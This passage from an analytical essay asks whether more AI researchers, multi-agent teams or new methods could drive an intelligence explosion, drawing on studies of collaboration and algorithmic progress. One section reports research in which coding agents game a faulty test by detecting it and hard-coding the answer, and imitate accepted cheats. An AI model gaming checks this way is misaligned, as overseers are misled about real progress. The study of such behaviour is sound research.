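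Lin and colleagues' more informative evidence comes from 89,575 papers in which authors stated their own contributions. The same scientist helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with people in the same city, but in only 51% when working remotely. The chance that two authors conceived the research together fell from 34% to 28%, and the fall was largest when one was much more cited than the other. Lin and colleagues think early ideas depend on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. For example, a scientist's half-formed suspicion about why an experiment failed may come out only in conversation.

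This matches the BITNET study, in which email helped most when the universities were near each other. It suggests that digital communication has helped scientists carry out research together more than it has helped them decide what to investigate.

### Is science already an intelligence explosion?

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network software, cited science as a whole as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In a 2017 essay, to which MIRI responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that civilisation has long been improving itself recursively, because scientists use the results of science, including computers and better instruments, to do more science. Yet he says this process advances at a roughly linear pace, in a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet adds in *The Singularity is not coming*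 that progress has been linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. He expects a self-improving AI to follow the same pattern.

In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says that no system improves in isolation and that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Useful discoveries also become harder to make, as Bloom and colleagues found across many industries.

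Some of the disagreement is about measurement. Crivello replies that civilisation has already gone exponential. The same history can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, as progress in computer chess does. But on either scale, anyone who expects an explosion has to explain why progress has stayed fairly steady while effort has grown.

Discoveries by human scientists do not directly increase the number of scientists. A new result in physics may eventually make society richer and help pay for more universities, but that takes decades, and people then decide how many scientists to train for reasons that have little to do with the discovery. Artificial researchers, by contrast, can increase their own number by making themselves cheaper to run.

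In the Jones model, steady growth in the number of researchers produces steady progress whether r is above or below 1. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 8% a year when r is 2 and by about 2% a year when r is 0.5. Either case would look much like the record Chollet describes, but progress would accelerate only in the first case once better technology increased the number of researchers. Steady progress in human science is therefore weak evidence about what would happen once AI did the research.

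The reply leaves part of Chollet's argument unanswered. Science doesn't create scientists, but it does improve itself through its tools, and a century of better tools has not made progress accelerate. His point about bottlenecks also applies to artificial researchers, who would still need chips for their experiments. But a bottleneck in one system doesn't show where the next system's bottleneck will be, or how much progress that system will make before reaching it.

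### Why the internet produced no explosion

The internet looks like a direct test of the idea that better-connected researchers progress faster. It connected millions of researchers and gave them almost instant access to one another's work, as Vinge had hoped when he listed networks among the routes to superhuman intelligence.

Muthukrishna and Henrich think it has sped up innovation. They cite countries' increasingly fast adoption of new technologies, and exponential growth in patents and publications about surgical techniques. The adoption figures cover 200 years, most of them before the internet, and they measure how fast inventions spread rather than how fast people make them. Patents and publications can increase just because more people are working. Neither kind of evidence shows that each researcher now achieves more.

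The studies in this section suggest several reasons why the gain was limited. Communication is only part of a scientist's work. If scientists spent a fifth of their time finding and exchanging information, making that instantaneous would let them do at most 1.25 times as much. They would still have to run experiments and work out which new papers were worth reading. Iaria and colleagues think choosing what to read is now the main difficulty in keeping up with the best research. The internet also transmits finished results better than tacit knowledge. Finally, it arrived while ideas were getting harder to find, so it may have prevented a slowdown, and that benefit can't be observed directly.

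Even without these obstacles, better communication alone would probably not have caused an explosion. In the Jones model, if everyone learns of new results sooner and becomes twice as productive, progress speeds up for a while and then returns to the rate set by growth in the number of researchers. If better communication raises λ from 0.5 to 0.7, the long-run rate rises by 40% and stays there. Neither change makes progress keep accelerating, because the internet mostly connected existing researchers. It also brought in some new ones, such as engineers at middle-ranked universities who could now work with the leading departments, but connecting a university produces that gain only once.

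## Groups of AI agents working together

Laboratories can use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to add researchers as well as connect them. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next great leap in intelligence will happen in this way, through new forms of social organisation, as they think earlier leaps did, rather than through one machine that keeps improving itself.

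### Earlier leaps and the next one

The essay claims that each earlier leap in intelligence combined existing minds in a new way instead of improving individual brains. In its account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could plan beyond one lifetime. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

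Writing is a good example, because it spread without requiring any change in people's brains. Primates are a poor example because, according to the "social brain hypothesis", which the essay cites, living in larger groups favoured the evolution of more capable brains, so individual minds improved too. All these changes also took centuries or far longer, which is too slow for an intelligence explosion.

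Evans and his co-authors claim that the best reasoning models already work by simulating a conversation among several points of view. They predict that the next intelligence explosion will grow out of billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They say that a single, all-powerful machine mind may never exist.

This prediction conflicts less with the research-effort claim than it may seem to, because a million copies of one AI system in one laboratory would also be a society. The essay adds that how the researchers are organized matters as well as their number, which in the Jones model would mean a higher λ. But it gives no growth rates, and its claim that the explosion is "already here" does not refer to a measured acceleration.

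### Conversations inside one model

Two of the essay's three authors also worked on the study that supplies its main evidence. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary LLMs. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the text, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreements.

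After adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base, and about 21 points more likely to change perspective. Gemini also identified separate voices with their own personalities and expertise, including five in one chemistry problem. To check its judgement, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names, and it estimated the number of speakers fairly accurately. But real debates have several speakers, so the check doesn't show that Gemini would find only one voice in the notes of a person who kept changing her mind.

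The researchers also tested whether conversation causes better answers. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that activates on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They varied its strength while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

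The feature clearly affects accuracy, but it also made the model check its work more often. People working alone say "oh" when they notice a mistake, so the improvement may not require a second voice. In the study's statistical breakdown, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain, though such a breakdown can miss habits that nobody measured.

The training experiments are more convincing. When the researchers rewarded a small model for correct answers, it began to question and contradict itself more often, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. They also trained some copies on solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue version of one model solved 38% of Countdown problems and the monologue version 28%. With a second model, the scores after 150 steps were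 40% and 18%. A copy of the first model trained on neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so in that case dialogue sped up learning but did not improve the final result.

Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the text records a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, do not count a model's reflection on its own work as collaboration, because one system still makes all the decisions. This second view is more useful for judging whether research effort drives an explosion. Voices inside one model take turns, draw on the same training data, and cannot run two experiments at once. They appeared because of how developers trained the model, so the study by Kim, Lai and colleagues is better evidence for the value of a training method than for that of more researchers.

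### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran experiments comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the other three, the agents debated as equals, took orders from a coordinator, or did both. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

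| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
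| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was almost zero. Financial analysis gained most because it divides easily. One agent can study news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effects on operations. In Minecraft, making an object takes a few steps that depend on one another. A single agent looks up the recipe, arranges the materials and makes the object. The teams split these steps among their agents and used much of their budget on messages about them.

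Coordination took many extra turns even when it helped. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team that combined a coordinator with debate took 44. In the formula that best fits the results, doubling the size of a team more than triples the number of turns, and a team of ten would need about 157. With a fixed budget, each agent therefore has less left for its own reasoning as the team grows.

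Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already scored above about 45%. This may be partly because a test has a maximum score, which leaves a team little room to improve on a good agent's score. Research has no maximum score, so we probably can't infer much about it from the 45% threshold. The experiments also had no more than nine agents in a team, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 problems for each combination.

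### Debate compared with repeated attempts

Many earlier studies gave teams an unfair advantage by comparing their answer with a single attempt, even though five agents that debate for two rounds use a model ten times. A fairer comparison is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies in this way. In one of them, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 74.7% for a vote among the same five agents before they debated.

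Across the nine studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than repeated attempts. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten sets of problems. One system beat the single agent by about 3 percentage points, and the other five lost by between 1.7 and 8.8 points.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, reports that debate beat repeated attempts by 1.3% with a similar amount of computation, and that a system in which some models combine the answers of others beat them by 2.7%. *PACE* found no advantage for either method on one of the same sets of problems. The two studies measured computation differently, one by running time and the other by the amount of text, and the differences in performance are small enough that the choice of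 measure could change the result.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a proof that helps explain the mixed results. If all the agents have the same evidence, nothing they say can add information about the answer. Discussion might still help them think, but so might letting one agent think for longer. Discussion can add information when each agent has different evidence, although the agents may fail to use it. In an experiment that gave each agent different clues, the team did worse than chance.

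### Agents that do research

Researchers usually have different evidence, because each experiment produces a result that nobody else has seen. Communication should therefore help more in research than in answering exam questions, and a few recent experiments suggest that it does. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, as measured by a score where lower is better. The team lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.9777 in 71 experiments, while six agents that could not see one another's work lowered it to 0.9833 in 50. The connected agents improved the score by over a third more, though they also ran more experiments.

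Adding agents or time was less useful in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026). Single agents that ran for longer stopped making progress well before using up their budget, because their proposals became more cautious as the record of past attempts grew. Progress also levelled off for agents working in parallel. Four agents that shared their progress but regularly discarded some of this history did best on all four tasks, beating the strongest alternative by 1.9% to 15%.

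Agents can duplicate work, the kind of waste that λ measures, even when they share results. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a programming task in which four agents shared their attempts and notes. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second version of each feature did not improve the best score. The agents could see what the others had finished but couldn't reliably see what they were about to try.

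*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, in which about ten thousand agents worked in laboratories that competed for computing time by writing proposals for other agents to review. Asked to improve the training of language models, one laboratory reported that starting from a smaller trained model reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other laboratories tested the underlying claim and disagreed about it. The saving would be a substantial discovery if it is real. However, nobody has yet compared this society with a simpler arrangement that used the same computing power, so the result can't show whether ten thousand agents were better than a hundred.

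### Correlated errors

Copies of one AI system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a laboratory asks 1,000 copies to estimate how much a new algorithm will speed up training, and each estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the average is typically wrong by 0.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about 5.5 points, because averaging does not remove the error the copies share.

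Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula from statistics to describe this:

effective number of judgements = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A group of N agents whose errors have correlation ρ is effectively N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.3, that is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more copies never raises the effective number above 1/ρ.

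| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Discussion can increase the correlation between agents' answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had 30 copies of a small model debate hard arithmetic problems, the copies' final answers were about as varied as 1.8 independent answers. When each copy reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others, the figure was about 6. Some of this agreement is harmless, since agents that are all correct also agree. But extra agents also soon added little when the researchers looked only at whether answers were right or wrong.

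Only teams of models from different developers escaped the limit in these tests. But in the trials by Kim, Gu and colleagues, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model.

The formula applies to judgements that a laboratory averages, but much of research doesn't involve averaging judgements. A thousand copies can each test a different idea, and the outcome of an experiment doesn't depend on what the copies expected. If anyone can check a solution easily, only one copy has to find it. Large numbers of copies are therefore much more useful for searching for solutions than for deciding which direction is most promising.

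The copies still have to think of different ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from LLMs, or roughly 200, were not duplicates. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared 219,655 ideas from AI agents with human papers in 155 research areas and concluded that the agents did not substantially widen the range of what scientists explore. A laboratory could reduce the overlap by assigning each copy a different direction, but it would then depend on whoever chose the directions, and another copy of the same system may have the same gaps.

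### How cheating spreads between agents

Connected agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions were not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and gave the answer needed to pass it.

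Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because acceptance looks like permission and because the record shows other agents how to cheat.

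In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams, a warning worked well if the system had not yet accepted a cheat, but 82% of agents cheated when the warning came with a cheat the system had already accepted.

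If a false improvement passed a flawed test in an automated laboratory, thousands of agents might copy it, and the laboratory would record rapid progress while its software hardly improved. People might not notice for some time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that produced enough research in a few weeks that people would need months to review it, by the paper's estimate.

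But cheating rates vary a lot between models. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, cheated 58% of the time after seeing one accepted cheat, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw one. The cheating also mostly didn't carry over to new conversations. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated about as often as agents whose predecessors had never seen a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread between agents in real research.

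### Google DeepMind's assessment

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives groups of agents a smaller role than Evans and his co-authors do. It discusses four ways AI might advance from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. These are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and groups of agents. All four could happen at once.

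The report gives reasons to expect AI organisations to work better than human ones. Human organisations need many layers of management partly because people can exchange only a limited amount of information, whereas an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. A group of agents could also start its own feedback loop. Specialised agents would do the same work with fewer resources, and the resources saved would be used to run more agents, which could then specialise further. The report illustrates the value of specialisation with Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food.

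This loop could begin without any improvement in the underlying model, so it would strongly support the research-effort claim if it worked. Genewein and colleagues are not sure that it will. They think human groups do better than individuals because members work in parallel and have different specialities. Today's AI groups mostly have only the first advantage, because their specialisation is often superficial, such as an instruction telling a general-purpose model to act as a reviewer. They leave open whether a group of identical LLMs can be much more intelligent than its members, and the experiments on correlated errors suggest that this will be difficult to achieve.

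Even so, the report says it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Like Chalmers's fallback argument, this one relies on speed and numbers, and it would hold even if teamwork added little.

### The agents are all language models

Every agent in these experiments was an LLM, and even the mixed teams only combined LLMs from different developers. The researchers varied how many agents there were and how they communicated, but not the kind of AI, so their results cannot show that the method is irrelevant. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion depends on particular AI methods can accept that teams of agents make discoveries faster and still maintain that only LLMs could form such teams.

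Differences between LLMs are a reason to take this objection seriously. More capable models did better in every kind of team that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested, and the best kind of team depended on the developer. In Vaid's experiments, the same accepted cheat influenced nearly every copy of one model and no copy of another. Systems built on a different principle might differ even more, and could be better or worse at working together.

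People also benefit from dividing up work and sharing results, and it would be surprising if only people and LLMs could do so. But Evans and colleagues give a reason LLMs might be unusually good at it: they learn from an enormous record of people communicating. An AI system that had learned without any text, by acting in a simulated world, might be an excellent researcher and still have trouble explaining its results to a colleague. Testing this would require repeating the same experiments with capable agents that aren't LLMs.

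## Whether past AI progress came from a few methods or many small gains

Researchers have changed language modelling methods several times since 2012, so the history of the field can provide some evidence about how much the method matters, unlike experiments that use only LLMs. However, compute also grew enormously over the same years. If one or two inventions produced most of the improvement, that favours the method claim. If the improvement came from thousands of small gains, a million extra researchers could probably supply more of them.

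### Measuring progress by the compute it saves

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute a new method saves at equal performance. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new one needs 100, the new method has a threefold "compute-equivalent gain". For language models, the score is normally the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on.

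Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a known formula for the loss of a trained model:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A, B, a and b are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage each year. The rates of increase that best fitted the data implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

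At about that rate, efficiency would have improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold in the same period, so even on this estimate, extra compute contributed more than better methods did.

The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. In their main formula, they assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. On that assumption, they credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Most of the rest seemed to come from a steady series of other improvements.

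Those improvements are hard to identify. In a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, one of the study's authors, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Ho's personal best guess is that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, which would make the newer model's methods roughly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two designs don't look very different.

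### Removing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find where the gains came from. They built a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from a later revision of the paper, which was first published in November 2025.

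| Part of the network or its training | Newer choice and older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal values | Before each step, not after | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | AdamW, not plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| How the network represents word order | Rotary, not sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU, not GeLU | 1.17 |
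| How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Several common schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Each gain is small, and the combined gain is smaller than the separate estimates predict. Multiplying those estimates, including one for the switch to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain over the older kind of network. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with that network, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain. For four changes made since 2017, multiplication predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

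Their explanation is that the parts of a network suit one another. A modern car fitted with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, so judging the modern engine by that swap would overstate its contribution. Similarly, if thousands of artificial researchers in an automated laboratory each measured an improvement separately, multiplying their results could greatly exaggerate the laboratory's progress.

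Gundlach and colleagues then added generous estimates from other studies for components they had not tested, including better training data. The total was about 76-fold, and the 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times as large.

### Two changes that helped more at larger scale

The missing gains could be explained by methods that save more compute in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTM networks, the standard design for language before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes and tracked how the avoidable part of the loss fell as compute increased.

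Their fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable loss by about 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4 (the 7.9-fold gain from the previous experiment), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The changes made to the transformer since 2017 showed no such pattern. As compute grew, old and new versions improved at nearly the same rate.

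The other change that mattered more at scale was a better balance between model size and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together, so developers with more compute must choose how much to increase each. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, most of the increase went into model size. A developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found, in work that produced a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow about equally, or about ten times each in this example. Following the 2020 rule wasted little compute at first, but the waste grew as developers used more compute.

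Extended to the compute that developers used in 2023, the results give this reconstruction:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains of this kind multiply. Without those two changes, the total gain would fall from 3,360-fold to 2.6-fold.

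If transformers save more compute relative to LSTMs as they get bigger, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without anyone inventing anything. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. Each year's model would have saved more compute than the last, compared with an LSTM of the same performance, and a researcher fitting a trend would have recorded steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of ever-larger modern transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

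### How reliable the reconstruction is

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the reconstruction extends the results to more than ten thousand times as much compute. If the difference between the slopes of the two curves were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the tested range. But the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that conclusion is safer than the figure of 3,360.

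The study also used only one baseline, a basic single-layer LSTM. It left out later designs such as xLSTM, and researchers have spent far more effort learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a bigger advantage on longer texts.

The reconstruction also explains less of the 22,000-fold estimate than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues say their total falls short by a factor of 6.5, but they count from 2012, whereas Ho and colleagues counted from 2014. If compute requirements halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be about 93,000-fold and the shortfall about 28-fold. Some of the shortfall may come from data or untested improvements. The original estimate could also be too high, which would make the real shortfall smaller. Parker Whitfill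 has argued that the kind of data Ho and colleagues used could exaggerate progress by about a factor of ten.

The mixture-of-experts method is in the "everything else" row but may also belong with the large changes. It saves computation by using only a few parts of the network to process each token. Gundlach and colleagues give it a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching about 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. If either is right, small improvements contributed even less to past progress than the table suggests.

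### Better data

None of these experiments varied the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

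The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and used a trained classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Such work requires patience and many experiments, but not an invention on the scale of the transformer. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the people who did this work were ordinary machine-learning researchers with no other expertise, so AI systems that could do machine-learning research could do it too.

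This is the best historical evidence for many small gains, but the comparison starts in 2019, so it leaves out the transformer. The yearly rate that Patel and Han report implies that improving data and recipes together brought a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying their separate gains would give. Careful data selection may also help small models most. Patel and Han suggest that large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm when compute was high enough.

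Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds changes that improve efficiency, many by about 1.2-fold, some by twofold and a few by tenfold. He guessed that together they amounted to about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) objects that seven years at this rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps tenfold, excluding the transformer and the better balance of model size and training data.

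Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, finds that they spend more time idle waiting for one another, and then fixes the problem, its engineers have done difficult work. But the fix only makes usable the compute that the company had already paid for, so counting it as a separate gain would count the same compute twice. Byrnes says that he has no experience training LLMs, while Amodei has a great deal, and Byrnes is making this argument without access to the companies' internal figures.

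Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips and eightfold from better data. This breakdown is guesswork, but it shows how several moderate savings could produce a large one when both models are transformers.

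### One method, with more and more compute

The record of past progress can support either side. The transformer improved efficiency more than all the other tested changes combined, which fits the view that progress depends on particular methods. But most of its benefit appeared only as developers used more compute. At the smallest scale tested, it improved efficiency less than eightfold, and if developers had never used more compute than that, the transformer would look like one useful improvement among several.

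The transformer may also have affected only the speed of progress. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that r, developers who had kept using LSTMs would have needed just over four extra years of growth to make up for a 352-fold disadvantage. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts calculations and ignores how long they take. An LSTM has to read a text in order, so its training is difficult to spread over thousands of chips. Its disadvantage would also increase as models grew. A four-year delay would not have prevented the progress, but it could decide whether progress is fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion.

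For a software intelligence explosion, what matters is how much methods would have improved if compute had not grown. Forethought calculated this from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which put the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold. If every model had used 10¹⁸ calculations, which is tiny by present standards, the gain would have been 155-fold. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that improvement would still have come from the transformer, so progress at fixed compute would have been very slow without it.

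This seems to make a software explosion less likely, but Forethought argues that it could be evidence for or against one. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, a laboratory with far more chips than anyone has today might find many improvements that would be useless at current scale. Past progress at a fixed, low level of compute would then be weak evidence of what a million researchers could find at a high level.

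The record also covers only part of AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and study only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They cite an estimate that the later move to reasoning models brought about the same gain as using ten times as much pretraining compute. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models probably works better at larger scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before it can earn any reward, but nobody has measured the effect properly.

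### Was the transformer bound to be found?

If the transformer was a lucky accident, a research effort without that luck might have stalled. The Financial Times' *Transformers* describes a moment of serendipity in early 2017, when two Google researchers, Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit, were discussing a new approach to translation in a hallway.

However, most of the transformer's parts already existed. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and two colleagues had added attention to a translation network that read one word at a time. Researchers had since applied attention within a single text, and residual connections had come from computer vision. A Stanford lecture (2026) presents both as answers to the same problem, the loss of information over many steps in older networks. The Google team's main change was to drop the step-by-step reading and rely on attention.

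The team also had a practical reason to try this. According to the *LLM History Series*, LSTMs were slow to train because the work did not divide well across Google's new chips. Another of the inventors, Noam Shazeer, told The Batch's *AI Transformed* that his ideas come mostly from building on old ones and looking for more efficient ways to do a computation. Any other group with such chips would have had the same incentive, but few had comparable hardware.

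In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel points out that many researchers already saw attention as a way to train in parallel and to connect distant parts of a text. A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the delay. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold with 2017 levels of compute, and their curves imply that it would still have been large with 2015 levels, at roughly 25-fold to 35-fold.

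But an invention looks easier in hindsight. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would derive the transformer step by step from very simple language models. Even if the tutorial showed that only a few steps were needed, those steps may have been hard to identify in 2015, when researchers had to choose among many other plausible ideas.

Simultaneous discovery is better evidence, because it doesn't rely on hindsight. Many people invented the light bulb, and Darwin and Wallace discovered natural selection separately, which suggests that several people are often able to find an idea at about the same time. Attention fits this pattern. *Pandemonium*, a history of the transformer, notes that several other groups were exploring the underlying idea at the time. It also quotes an email in which Bahdanau said that the idea would have been found not much later if he and the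 others involved had never worked on deep learning. The complete transformer is a weaker example, since one team combined parts that several people had invented. Examples of simultaneous discovery also leave out ideas that nobody has had yet, so they can't show how long a typical discovery takes.

Forethought argues that as compute grew, researchers could not have overlooked the transformer for long, because even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at the scale of 2026. Byrnes makes a similar point about the balance between model size and data. Getting this balance wrong mattered little until models became very large, and researchers corrected it fairly soon after that.

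If methods come within reach in this way, more researchers should find them sooner. Suppose the field took two years to notice a possible invention. With ten times as many researchers, all searching independently, the expected wait would be about ten weeks. The extra researchers would save much less time if they were copies of one AI system and overlooked the same things.

### Architectures that match the transformer

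The transformer now has competitors. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes commercial models, such as Jamba and Qwen3-Next, that combine attention with state space models, which are newer networks that carry a running summary forward somewhat as an LSTM does. It reports that these hybrids process text about three times as fast as transformers. If several designs work equally well, perhaps the choice among them never mattered much.

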